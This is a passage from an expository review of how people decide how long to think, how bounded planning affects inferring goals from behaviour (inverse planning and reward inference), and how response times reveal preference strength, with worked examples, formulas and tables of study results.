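Suppose the woman with the fixed boundary has one minute in all, half her pairs are easy and half are hard, and moving to the next pair takes a second. She wins about 27 points, but she would win about 39 if she could recognise the hard pairs at once and guess. She can't do this, but if she is still undecided after a couple of seconds, the pair is probably hard, so a time limit on each pair would give her part of the extra 12 points.

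Later research on risky choices found a similar mistake. In *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs*, Olschewski, Mullett and Stewart had people choose between lotteries and varied both the opportunity cost of time and what people knew in advance about the difference between the lotteries. People responded to the opportunity cost, but they took too long to choose when they did not know how large the difference was.

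Khodadadi (2017), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, reports an experiment that gave participants no cue to how hard each trial was. The best policy was to use a stopping boundary that fell over time in the same way on every trial. According to the fitted models, participants instead tried to work out how hard each trial was and chose a boundary to match.

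These results can be consistent with the food choices that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed, where falling boundaries fitted most people better than flat ones, because a falling boundary can still fall too slowly. People may notice that a decision is taking a long time but be too slow to conclude that it hardly matters which option they take.

People can also stop too early. The 2025 article *Pause before action* recommends making them wait briefly before they answer. Its simulations and experiment suggest that the benefit of thinking minus its cost peaks after a fairly short time, so a brief pause may help where a long one would not. A cut-off and a compulsory pause could both be useful, for different people or on different tasks.

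### Measuring how far people are from the best time

Some experiments find that people are very good at judging how long to think. *Knowing when to move on* (Jarvstad, Rushton and colleagues, 2012) compared people's decisions about how long to spend on perceptual and reasoning tasks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *People Know When to Move On*, participants judged the direction of moving dots or did mental arithmetic. They gained a point for each right answer, lost one for each wrong answer and could attempt as many problems as they liked in a fixed period. On both kinds of task, they earned nearly as many points as they would have with perfect timing.

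But earnings may hardly change when people think for too long or too little. The bookseller with 20-second sales could think two thirds longer than he should, recalling five readers per customer instead of three, and still make 98% as many correct recommendations. Nearly perfect earnings therefore show that people lose little by their timing, which is often what matters in practice, but not that their timing is right.

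Jarvstad and colleagues also gave their participants time to get used to the tasks before the decisions counted. If all the problems are about equally hard, a person can settle on one good pace. Oud and others mixed close and clear decisions in the same series, so no single pace was right for all of them.

Many laboratory tasks are so fast that the best policy is to be hasty, so ordinary caution looks like a mistake. In one task slow enough to reward caution, the average participant was very close to the best policy, and about as many people were too hasty as too cautious.

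People may also differ in how much they mind spending time on the task, and earnings alone don't capture this. In his doctoral thesis, Bhui proposed a test that allows each person their own cost of time. It first uses a person's choices and response times to estimate how fast they gather evidence and where they set their stopping boundary. It then works out the cost per second at which that boundary would be the best one. The test checks only whether this cost stays the same when the problems get harder or the pay goes up, as it should if the person is thinking efficiently.

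Bhui ran two online experiments of this kind, in which people judged which way dots were moving. In the first, labelled blocks of easy and hard problems alternated at random. All 20 people he analysed spent less time on hard problems than on easy ones, an average of 2.02 seconds against 2.94. The test still rejected efficient timing for 8 of them, who spent too long on the hard problems compared with the easy ones.

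In the second experiment, all the problems were hard, and a correct answer earned either 1 cent or 5 cents. People took an average of 1.66 seconds for 1 cent and 2.74 seconds for 5 cents, a much smaller increase than a fivefold rise in pay should have produced. The person whose choices were most consistent went from 1.05 seconds to 4.56. The test rejected efficient timing for 18 of 20 people, even though Bhui had already excluded anyone who answered faster when the pay was higher.

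These rejections depend on how much people valued being right, as well as the pay. If being right felt as good as another 3 cents, the two rewards were worth 4 and 8 cents to them, so the reward only doubled and a smaller change in thinking time would have been reasonable. Bhui points out that testing more pay levels could help to separate such feelings from poor timing. This explanation doesn't work for the first experiment, because a correct answer paid the same on easy and hard problems, and a fixed liking for being right would have applied equally to both.

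Passing the test doesn't prove that a person's timing is efficient either. Each person did only 100 problems of each kind, which may be too few to detect a moderate mistake. The participants also had little practice, and in longer experiments with moving dots, people who at first put too much weight on accuracy came closer to the best policy with experience.

### Planned and actual time

People often have to decide how much time to give a task before they know much about it. Avoyan, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Planned vs. Actual Attention*, tested how well they do this. They showed 62 students pairs of simple two-player games with two possible moves per player. The students looked at each pair for 10 seconds, then decided how to divide a block of thinking time between the two games without knowing how long the block would be.

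To make the plans matter, the experimenters had the students play one pair of games under the time limits the students had chosen. The block turned out to be 90 seconds, so a student who had given 40% to the first game had 36 seconds for it and 54 for the second. The students played the other pairs with no time limit while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each game.

The students' plans did not match the time they spent. Their plans depended heavily on features that stood out, such as the highest and lowest payoffs, which are not a reliable sign of how hard a game is. The time they spent depended more on how strategically complicated the game was.

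We can't tell from the mismatch which division of time was better. Students who found a game unexpectedly complicated may have been right to spend longer on it, or more thought may not have helped. In a second experiment, 40 other students could change their move at any point during a minute. In most of the games, their choices depended on how long they had been thinking, so planning their time badly could affect what they chose.

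Before people start thinking about a decision, they may have to estimate the value of thinking from cues such as large payoffs. Once they start, they find out how difficult the problem is and can adjust how long they spend on it. A person might therefore be bad at saying in advance how long a decision deserves and still stop at a reasonable time.

### What a good test needs

A convincing test must measure the benefit of thinking longer independently of the thinking times that benefit is meant to explain. Russek and colleagues used a chess program to measure it, which works only because the program plays better than people do. In other tasks, an experimenter can interrupt people at different times and see how good their answers are. People's own ratings are less reliable, as the food-choice experiments showed.

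The test also needs an independent measure of the cost of thinking. The experimenter can measure this cost, as Russek and colleagues did with win rates, or impose it. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij imposed it on choices between gambles. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (2025), Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen varied it in judgments of moving dots.

Finally, testing the efficient model requires a rival model that could explain the same data. In one candidate, a person always thinks until they reach the same level of confidence, whatever the stakes and however little time they have. The table compares this person with an efficient thinker on separate problems with a fixed price per second.

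| Change in the experiment | Efficient thinker | Thinks until equally sure |
|---|---|---|
| Options are closer in value, without warning | Often takes longer, but gives up eventually | Takes longer |
| A correct answer earns more | Takes longer | No change |
| Each second costs more | Takes less time | No change |
| A cut-off ends slow decisions | Earns no more | May earn more |

The comparison that Chabris and colleagues made, shown in the first row, hardly separates the two accounts. The rival account could also explain much of the link between benefit and move time in chess, since players are likely to feel unsure in positions with a high expected benefit. It is harder to reconcile with the effect of the time setting, unless players require less certainty before moving when they have less time.

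With a numerical prediction, an experimenter can test how much a person's thinking time changes as well as whether it rises or falls. The woman with the $10 problem should think for 32 seconds when each second costs 10 cents. The experimenter can interrupt her in practice rounds to learn how quickly her answers improve, then double the price to 20 cents a second. If she thinks efficiently, she should now stop after about 18 seconds. If she always thinks until she can expect 80% of the prize, she will still take 32. If she takes 25, she has responded to the price, but not by enough.

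## Inferring goals from choices made with limited planning

The experimenters who timed people's decisions mostly knew what the participants wanted, because they had paid them to pursue it. Outside a laboratory, an observer usually has to infer what someone wants from what they do. Goal inference means finding the goal or reward function that best explains the observed behaviour. A reward function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the person values it.

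To do this, the onlooker needs a model of how the person chooses. For each possible goal, the model gives the probability of the actions the onlooker saw. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, as it did for the onlooker who wondered whether the flat hunter minded noise:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Computer scientists call inferring reward functions from behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning". Psychologists who study how people read each other's intentions call the Bayesian version "inverse planning". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two as parallel lines of work.

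A person's planning limits affect P(actions | goal), the probability of their actions given their goal. If we calculate this probability for someone who plans better than they can, a route they took because they couldn't work out a better one will look like the route they wanted.

### The walker and the two exits

A man leaving a large park can use a nearby exit on his left or a distant one on his right, at the end of some winding paths. He takes the left exit, and an onlooker wants to know which one he would rather have used. If he doesn't mind walking, distance matters only because it makes a route harder to plan.

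The onlooker starts with even odds on the two goals and on whether the walker is a far-sighted or a short-sighted planner. A far-sighted planner heads for his preferred exit with probability 0.9. A short-sighted planner does the same when both exits are near, but otherwise goes left with probability 0.9, whichever exit he prefers.

If the onlooker assumes the walker is far-sighted, the probability that he prefers the left exit is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. If the onlooker allows that the walker could be either far-sighted or short-sighted, going left is weaker evidence. A walker who prefers the right exit would go left with probability 0.1 if he is far-sighted and 0.9 if he is short-sighted, which averages 0.5. The probability that he prefers the left exit is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

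The next day the walker starts near both exits and goes right. If the onlooker assumes the walker plans far ahead, the two choices cancel out and the probability of the left goal returns to 0.50. The table shows the results when the onlooker allows for both kinds of planner.

| Preferred exit | Planner | Before | After he goes left, right exit distant | After he goes right, both exits near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
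| Left | Far-sighted | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Left | Short-sighted | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Right | Far-sighted | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Right | Short-sighted | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The right goal and short sight now each have a probability of 0.83. The two onlookers also make different predictions about the next time the right exit is far away. The one who assumes far sight gives the walker a 50% chance of going left, and the one who allows for both planners gives him an 83% chance.

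Seeing the walker make the same choice more often would not have helped. If he had gone left ten times when the right exit was distant, the onlooker who assumes he plans far ahead would have been almost certain that he preferred the left. The other onlooker's confidence that he did could never have risen above two thirds, because a short-sighted planner goes left whenever the right exit is distant, whichever exit he prefers.

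### Why the Boltzmann rule falls short

Inverse models often use the Boltzmann choice rule, in which people choose better options more often. Under this rule, the chance of a mistake depends on how much the options are worth, not on how hard they are to find. Suppose the walker values his preferred exit at 10 and the other at 8. With the reliability parameter β at 1.1, the rule predicts that he will take the preferred exit 90% of the time, whether it is round the corner or behind a dozen turnings.

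Now suppose he is short-sighted, prefers the right exit and starts equally often near it and far from it. He goes right on 90% of the days he starts near it and 10% of the days he starts far from it, which is half the time overall. A modeller who fits one Boltzmann rule to all his walks will conclude that he values the exits equally or chooses at random. Letting β change from day to day doesn't solve the problem, because β would have to be negative for him to go left on 90% of the days he starts far from the right exit, which amounts to assuming that he seeks out what he likes less.

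The modeller could instead lower the right exit's value to account for the longer walk. That would fit his choices, but it would also imply that a signpost wouldn't change his route, when it might. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a maze in which the length of the walk can't explain the choice. A traveller who has shown that he prefers an orange star settles for a blue one when the orange star is harder to find, even though the best route to it is no longer than before.

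### Ignorance and temptation

Some mistakes come from false beliefs or temptation rather than limited planning. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. A model that treats the smoking as random error could predict it well and still be wrong about what the person values.

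The model starts from the Boltzmann rule and adds two departures from ideal choice. People may have false beliefs about the world, which they update by Bayes' rule as they learn more. They may also discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how impatient they are. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. After 30 days, they would change their mind and take the $100.

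Evans and colleagues call people who don't see this coming "Naive" and those who do "Sophisticated". They illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who both want to eat at a vegetarian café, though the shortest route there passes a donut shop. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, and the café is worth 2 on arrival and 8 one step later. The café is better in total, by 10 to 4. At the start, the shop is four steps away and the café six. With *k* = 1, Alice values the café at 2/7 + 8/8 = 1.29 and the donut at 10/5 − 6/6 = 1.00, so she sets off for the café. At the shop door, she values the donut at 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café at only 2.67, so she goes in.

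Beth has the same preferences but knows that if she took the short route, she would get a donut at the shop, worth 1.00. An eight-step detour avoids the shop and leads to the café, worth 1.02, so she takes it.

To infer what a person wants from the path they took, Evans and colleagues consider many combinations of five unknowns: what each place is worth to the person, what they believe, whether they discount the future and foresee doing so, how steeply they discount it, and how noisy their choices are. They calculate the probability of the observed path under each combination and apply Bayes' rule. Alice's path implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, the café must be worth more to her than the donut, but not by too much. With the figures above, she would have walked past the shop if the café had been worth 32 in total.

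If a noodle shop on Beth's way is closed, she may also have taken that path because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The more likely it is that she thought the shop was open, the more the model raises its estimate of how much she values noodles.

In one example, someone eats at a donut shop twice and at the café once, taking a detour like Beth's on the café visit. A model that leaves out temptation infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café.

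Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with human judgement. They showed 120 people evidence that the walker liked the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two paths. The highest-rated explanations were that the walker gave in to temptation on one path and avoided it on the other. Other people explained the paths without that evidence, in a setting where the walker might have been ignorant. They more often mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. Of the 50 people who saw the two donut visits and one café visit, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

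The 54% has a reported margin of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split, but it is still far from what we would expect if people simply assumed the most frequent choice was the favourite. The diners were made up, so there was no true preference to recover. The experiments therefore test whether the model infers preferences from behaviour as people do, and people's inferences can be wrong.

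### Planning a little at a time

Alice misjudges her future self, but in the model she still works out every consequence of every route. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) limits how much the agent plans. The agent plans for a while, acts on the partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. It may have to turn back, or may make a mistake it can't undo.

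Their main example is a maze with locked doors, keys and three coloured gems. Each key works only once, so a player who spends one on the wrong door may never reach the gem they want. The model generates the player's behaviour in five steps:

1. The player has a goal *g*, with prior probability P(g).
2. The player keeps or extends their plan, with probability P(p | s, p⁻, g). Here *s* is the current state of the maze, p⁻ is the plan so far and *p* is the new plan.
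3. The player takes an action *a* from the plan, with probability P(a | s, p).
4. The maze changes to a new state s′, with probability P(s′ | s, a).
5. The onlooker sees o′, a possibly imperfect view of that state, with probability P(o′ | s′).

The limit on thinking is in the second step. The player examines possible future states one at a time, and the number they examine before acting is their planning budget. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw this budget from a negative binomial distribution. It is as if the player kept tossing a coin that lands heads with probability *q*, examined one state for each head, and stopped at the *r*-th tail. With their usual settings of *r* = 2 and *q* = 0.95, the budget averages 38 states. Lowering *q* to 0.8 reduces the average to 8.

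The player tends to examine promising states first:

P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

Here f(s, g) is the cost of reaching state *s* plus a rough estimate of the distance from there to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. In the gem maze, the estimate ignores walls, so a gem behind a wall can look close. When the budget runs out, the player heads for the last state they chose to examine.

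The formula looks like the Boltzmann rule, but the randomness is in the planning, and once the player has a plan, they follow it. A few steps in one direction can therefore be strong evidence of a particular plan, whereas a Boltzmann model treats each step as a separate choice that could be a mistake.

To infer the goal, the onlooker adds up every way in which it could have led to the observations:

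P(g | observations) ∝ P(g) · Σ Π P(o′ | s′) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(a | s, p) · P(p | s, p⁻, g)

The product Π runs over the steps so far, and the sum Σ runs over every possible sequence of states, actions and plans. There are too many sequences to list, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the sum with a sample of hypotheses called particles. Each particle pairs a goal with a plan for reaching it. With three gems and ten particles per goal, the onlooker starts with 30 particles.

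After each move, the onlooker compares it with each particle's prediction and reduces the weight of the particles that were wrong. The method can also replace failing particles with copies of successful ones, and bring back an abandoned goal that has become plausible again. The onlooker extends a particle's plan only when the player has reached the end of it. This saves a lot of computation, because a standard Boltzmann model needs the value of every action under every goal to calculate how bad a mistake was.

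Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method with eight human observers, who watched ten journeys through the maze and judged the player's goal every six steps. Six of the journeys were inefficient or ended in failure. The method's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. In one journey, the player collects a key, then turns back for a second key that is needed only for the blue gem. At that point, the observers and the method both switched to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann model continued to favour the yellow one because it assumes that undoing an earlier step is a fairly likely mistake.

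This was a pilot study, and the researchers designed the journeys to include the kinds of mistakes their model describes. They also tested accuracy on simulated planners in four settings. The table gives the percentage of journeys in which each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter of the journey and after three quarters.

| Setting | Possible goals | Limited-planning model | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model with hindsight |
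|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | 3 | 53, then 67 | 33, then 92 | 42, then 86 |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74, then 74 | 33, then 33 | 44, then 80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78, then 91 | 42, then 56 | 73, then 96 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 65, then 87 | 5, then 5 | 94, then 100 |

The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than guessing in the gem maze and the server attacks, because it couldn't finish its calculations. The version "with hindsight" was given the whole journey in advance and focused its calculations on the states that came up. A real onlooker couldn't use this version, but it separates the problem of speed from that of wrong assumptions. By three quarters of the way through, it beat the limited-planning model in all four settings, so much of the limited-planning model's advantage comes from speed. That model's assumptions seem to help most early on,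 when it was ahead in three of the four settings.

A smaller test used real people whose goals the researchers knew. Five people produced 30 journeys each. Three quarters of the way through a journey, the method identified the right goal in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in the word game, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. The sample was very small and the test didn't compare the method with a rival model, but the results are direct evidence that a rough model of limited planning can recover human goals.

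### Inferring the planning budget

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the distribution of budgets in advance. If the onlooker sets it wrongly, a short-sighted person may seem to want whatever was easy to reach. Jacob and colleagues infer the budget along with the goal. Their latent inference budget model ("latent" means unobserved) gives each person or group *i* its own distribution of budgets, p_i(n), where *n* is the amount of planning. The probability of an action is then

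P(a | s) = Σ p_i(n) · π(a | s; R, n)

The sum runs over all budgets, and π(a | s; R, n) is the probability that someone with reward function *R* who plans for *n* steps takes action *a* in state *s*. In the walker example, the onlooker used a sum of this kind to get the probability that a walker who prefers the right exit goes left: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. To fit the model, Jacob and colleagues add up the logarithms of this sum for all observed actions and look for the rewards and budget distributions that maximize the total.

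Modelling people with different planning budgets would generally require running the planner separately for each budget. For budgets from 1 to 20 steps, that would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps of planning for each choice. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and still give an answer, so one run of 20 steps is enough. Its answer after five steps, for example, is the one a person with a budget of five would use. Jacob and colleagues prove that three common ways of planning work like this, and apply each to a different task.

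| Task | Separate budgets for | Model predicts | Inferred budgets | Rival with inferred noise or search settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Each simulated traveller | Next move | 44% | 20% |
| Colour game | Skill levels | Intended colour | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour game | Difficulty levels | Intended colour | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess | Player ratings | Next move | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess | Opponent ratings | Next move | 44.17% | 43.84% |
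| Chess | Time settings | Next move | 44.15% | 43.61% |

Jacob and colleagues simulated five travellers in mazes with five exits that had different rewards. Each traveller had a planning budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves. It looked that many moves ahead, used distance to the exits to estimate the value of each position it could reach, and favoured the move that led to the best one. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of new moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model.

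This is a large gap, but the data were synthetic and came from the same kind of planner that the model assumes. The 20% is also a weak baseline, since a random choice among four directions would be right 25% of the time. The 44% is the share of moves predicted correctly, not the share of goals recovered. Because the model estimated the budgets so well, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from the estimated rewards, which describe what the traveller wanted.

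The colour game used human data from 46,994 rounds in which a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A literal speaker simply names the colour. A speaker who thinks further considers how the listener will interpret the name, and might call a purple "blue" if another of the colours is a more obvious purple. The budget is the number of steps of this reasoning. The game tests how well the model infers intentions, because it has to work out which colour the speaker meant. Allowing for budgets gave no consistent gain, and when Jacob and colleagues grouped the games by difficulty, the Boltzmann version did slightly better. Even a literal model scored 83.3%, so there was little room for improvement.

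The inferred budgets make more sense. They indicate that speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest games, and that the weakest players spoke literally while stronger players sometimes reasoned further.

In chess, the budget is the number of positions that a search program examines before it chooses a move. The rival model fixes the length of the search and varies how much the player trusts first impressions over the results of the search. When the researchers grouped players by rating, inferring budgets raised accuracy slightly, from about 43.8% to 44.2%. A model that imitated human moves without any search already reached 42.1%.

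As in the colour game, the inferred budgets are more informative than the accuracy. The budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time. The effect of time is the easiest to believe, since Russek and colleagues also found that players thought longer when they had more time. The larger budgets of stronger players are harder to interpret, because these players may see good moves at a glance. A model that assumes the same first impressions for everybody could then infer a longer search than took place.

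Jacob and colleagues assumed that every chess player was trying to win, so they did not infer what the players wanted. They inferred human intentions only in the colour game, where the budgets made little difference. The evidence from people therefore supports the inferred budgets more than the inferred goals.

### Planning that changes with the situation

A person's planning budget may change from one moment to the next. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure, and stopped considering a line of action once it led to a large loss. Their model lets the amount of planning depend on the situation:

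P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) · π_h(a | s)

Here *h* is the number of steps ahead over which the person adds up rewards, and π_h is the behaviour of someone who plans that far. For rewards further ahead, the model uses a rough learned estimate. The model first learns the planners together with one reward function that they all share, then finds the mixture of planners that best matches what people do in each situation.

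Kim and colleagues applied the model to 52 people guiding a figure across a road in a simulator and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. In road crossings not used to fit the model, its top choice matched the person's action 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a standard model that assumes unlimited foresight. On the motorway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

These gains are much larger than the ones in chess, and they come from people. But a mixture of several planners is more flexible than a single planner, so better predictions don't show that people look ahead by those amounts. Kim and colleagues also report that the shared reward function was consistent with the one the standard model learned. Allowing for limited foresight therefore improved predictions of how people acted without much changing what the model inferred they wanted. Measures based on the inferred planning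 depth correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsive behaviour, which is some evidence that the measures reflect real differences between people.

Drivers may also make mistakes because they overlook something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver notices only some of the objects on the road, then plans perfectly as though the others weren't there. The model subtracts one point for each object the driver keeps in mind, so an object is worth noticing only if doing so improves the plan by more than one point. Drivers also have biases, such as a habit of ignoring ice. To infer these biases, the researchers add up the probability of the observed route over all the sets of objects the driver might have noticed.

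The researchers then tested whether a reward function could explain behaviour caused by an oversight. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice and so drove over two icy patches about equally often. To this behaviour they fitted a standard inverse model that allowed for a liking for ice, noisier choices and less concern for the future. The fitted driver mostly crossed only the first patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal at all. So an inverse model that leaves out a person's limits may fail to find any goal that explains the behaviour, which is worse than inferring the wrong one.

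Banerjee and colleagues took the reward function as known and inferred the biases, which is the reverse of goal inference. They recovered the biases of simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. They had not yet tried this on human drivers.

Other recent work widens the range of goals that can be inferred. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed a fixed list of possible goals, such as three gems, and acknowledged that human goals have no such limit. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes goals as short computer programs, which can express subgoals and their order. It tests each program by inverting a boundedly rational robot planner. The modeller also has to decide which hidden facts about a person to include, such as their goals and beliefs. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this by proposing a model for each question and then adjusting it.

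### Choosing what to observe

The walker's choice between two nearby exits revealed more about his goal than any number of choices with one exit far away. An experimenter can look for such situations in advance. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) looked for situations that reveal planning budgets in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*. They simulated players who looked one, two or three steps ahead in a clicking game like the one Callaway and others gave to people.

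When the routes were two steps long, all three kinds of player behaved almost identically, so the method identified the right kind a third of the time, no better than guessing. With routes of six steps, it was right 72% of the time. But when the players also differed in how much they could remember, routes of three steps gave the most information per click for four of the six kinds of player. An experimenter who has little time with each participant might therefore prefer shorter routes.

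If the experimenter can find out what some people want, they may not need a model of planning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. In the walker example, this would be like asking many people at the left exit which exit they had wanted. If they were the mixture of planners that the onlooker assumed, 64% of those who had started far from the right exit would say the left. The experimenter would learn this without having to work out how they planned.

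Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, this approach gives the best possible inferences with enough data. It came close to the highest possible score on an existing test with imperfect planners, and it worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations. But it works well only on people who behave like those it learned from. After learning from ordinary walkers, it would give the left goal a probability of 0.64 for a park keeper who knows every path, when the correct probability would be 0.90.

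## Inferring preferences from how long people take

Someone who observes a person's choice can often also observe how long it took. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, imagine offering Anne and Bob a choice between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. Both take the $40, but Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. Anne's speed suggests that she found the $40 more attractive than Bob did, so she is probably more patient.

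### Choice and time in one model

The drift-diffusion model gives a reason to expect this. Let the drift *v*, the rate at which evidence for the better option builds up, be the strength of the preference. Put the stopping boundaries at *a* and −*a*, with a higher *a* for a more careful person. If the evidence starts at zero and the noise has a standard deviation of √t after *t* seconds, then

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

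mean time = (a / v) · tanh(va)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that starts at zero and levels off at 1. If *v* is zero, the mean time is a². The formula for P is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options, with *v* as the difference in value and β equal to 2a.

| Boundary *a* | Drift *v* | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
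| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 |

With the boundary at 1, a stronger preference makes choices both more reliable and quicker. The mean decision time keeps falling even when choices are already almost perfectly reliable. Raising the drift from 2 to 3 increases the chance of choosing the better option only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but it cuts the mean time by nearly a third, to 0.33 seconds.

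These are averages, so a single response time can mislead. A nearly indifferent person sometimes decides quickly because noise carries the evidence to a boundary. Someone with a strong preference rarely takes very long, so an onlooker can learn more from one slow choice than from one quick choice.

### Telling care from indifference

The table's last row describes a careful woman with a clear preference, who takes 1.93 seconds on average. An onlooker who assumes that her boundary is 1 would expect her to average at most 1 second, even if she were completely indifferent. The onlooker will therefore conclude that she hardly cares which option she gets, although she would choose the same one 98 times in 100.

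Repeated choices can correct this mistake. If each choice scores +1 for one option and −1 for the other, her average score is tanh(*va*), or 0.964. Dividing that by her mean time of 1.93 seconds gives *v*/*a*, which is 0.5. The odds that she chooses the better option are about 55 to 1, and half the natural logarithm of those odds gives *va*, which is 2. Multiplying *v*/*a* by *va* gives *v*², which is 1, so *v* is 1 and *a* is 2. An indifferent person with the same mean time would choose each option half the time.

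An onlooker who sees each person choose only once needs other evidence about the boundary, such as how long the same person takes over other questions. If she spends two seconds even on choices between things she loves and things she hates, taking two seconds is not a sign of hesitation. Knowing the stakes also helps, because the onlooker can compare her with people who had as much to lose. Psychologists have the same difficulty when they measure ability by speed, and Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, recommend drift-diffusion models for separating ability from caution.

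Ranking one person's preferences by strength is easier, because v/a gives the right order without a separate estimate of *a* if her boundary is the same for every question. Comparing the strength of her preferences with Anne's or Bob's requires that estimate.

### Predicting preferences and choices from times

Konovalov and Krajbich tested these ideas on choices about risk, delayed rewards and sharing money. In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept the same gamble, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. Forty-four people refused. Those who refused slowly should have been closer to indifference, and they did tend to be less averse to losses over the whole experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted, but with so few people it could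 be due to chance.

In the other experiments, Konovalov and Krajbich picked a few questions on which most people agreed, and kept only the people who gave the popular answer. Their choices on these questions were identical, so only their response times could distinguish them. The median times had rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.84 with the preferences estimated from all of their choices. Each group had only 19 to 26 people.

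Response times can even be used to infer preferences without seeing the choices themselves. If a person is slow to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, they are probably near indifference, but a quick decision could mean either great patience or great impatience. A second question that raises the later sum to $50 can distinguish the two, because a patient person should find the decision easier and speed up, while an impatient person should slow down.

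To use this with real data, Konovalov and Krajbich took the slowest tenth of each person's decisions and calculated, for each one, the preference that would make the person indifferent between the two options. For example, someone indifferent between $25 today and $40 in 30 days has a discount rate of 0.02 a day. They then averaged these values to estimate the person's preference. These estimates didn't use the person's choices, but their correlations with estimates from choices ranged from 0.44 to 0.71.

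A full drift-diffusion model with one boundary for everybody did worse, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.57. Giving each person their own boundary raised three of the four correlations, to between 0.53 and 0.74, but the fourth fell to 0.09. The researchers also had to leave out people whose parameters they couldn't estimate reliably, including 16 of the 39 in the experiment on delayed rewards. Estimating a boundary for each person is therefore a good way to tell care from indifference only when each person has made many decisions.

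All these correlations compare two estimates of the same preferences, and the estimate from choices may be wrong too. A more direct test is whether response times predict what people will do. In two experiments, people answered every question twice. When choosing between delayed rewards, they had first taken a median of 1.36 seconds on choices they later reversed and 1.17 seconds on choices they repeated. For risky choices, the medians were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. Slower choices were still more likely to be reversed after the researchers accounted for the estimated difference in value between the options.

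Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, tested whether response times help predict choices in a new but related setting by comparing a logistic model, which uses only choices, with a drift-diffusion model, which also uses response times. Konovalov and Krajbich write that using response times improved predictions of food choices. *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* reports the same advantage in experiments with consumers, and says it was larger when the model predicted the choices of new people than when it predicted further choices by the same people.

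### When times reveal preferences whatever the noise

Each of these models assumes a particular kind of noise, and a wrong assumption can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a man chooses between swimming and the cinema every Saturday. On 60 Saturdays out of 100, he would enjoy swimming more by 1 point. On the other 40, there is a film he badly wants to see, and he would enjoy the cinema more by 3 points. He goes swimming more often, but on average he prefers the cinema by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. An onlooker who counts his choices and assumes symmetric noise will conclude that he prefers swimming.

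Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can rule out such cases. They assume only that a person decides faster on occasions when the difference in value is larger, apart from some technical conditions. If the person chooses *x* with probability *p* and *y* otherwise, *x* must be at least as good as *y* on average whenever

F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F_x(t) for every time *t*

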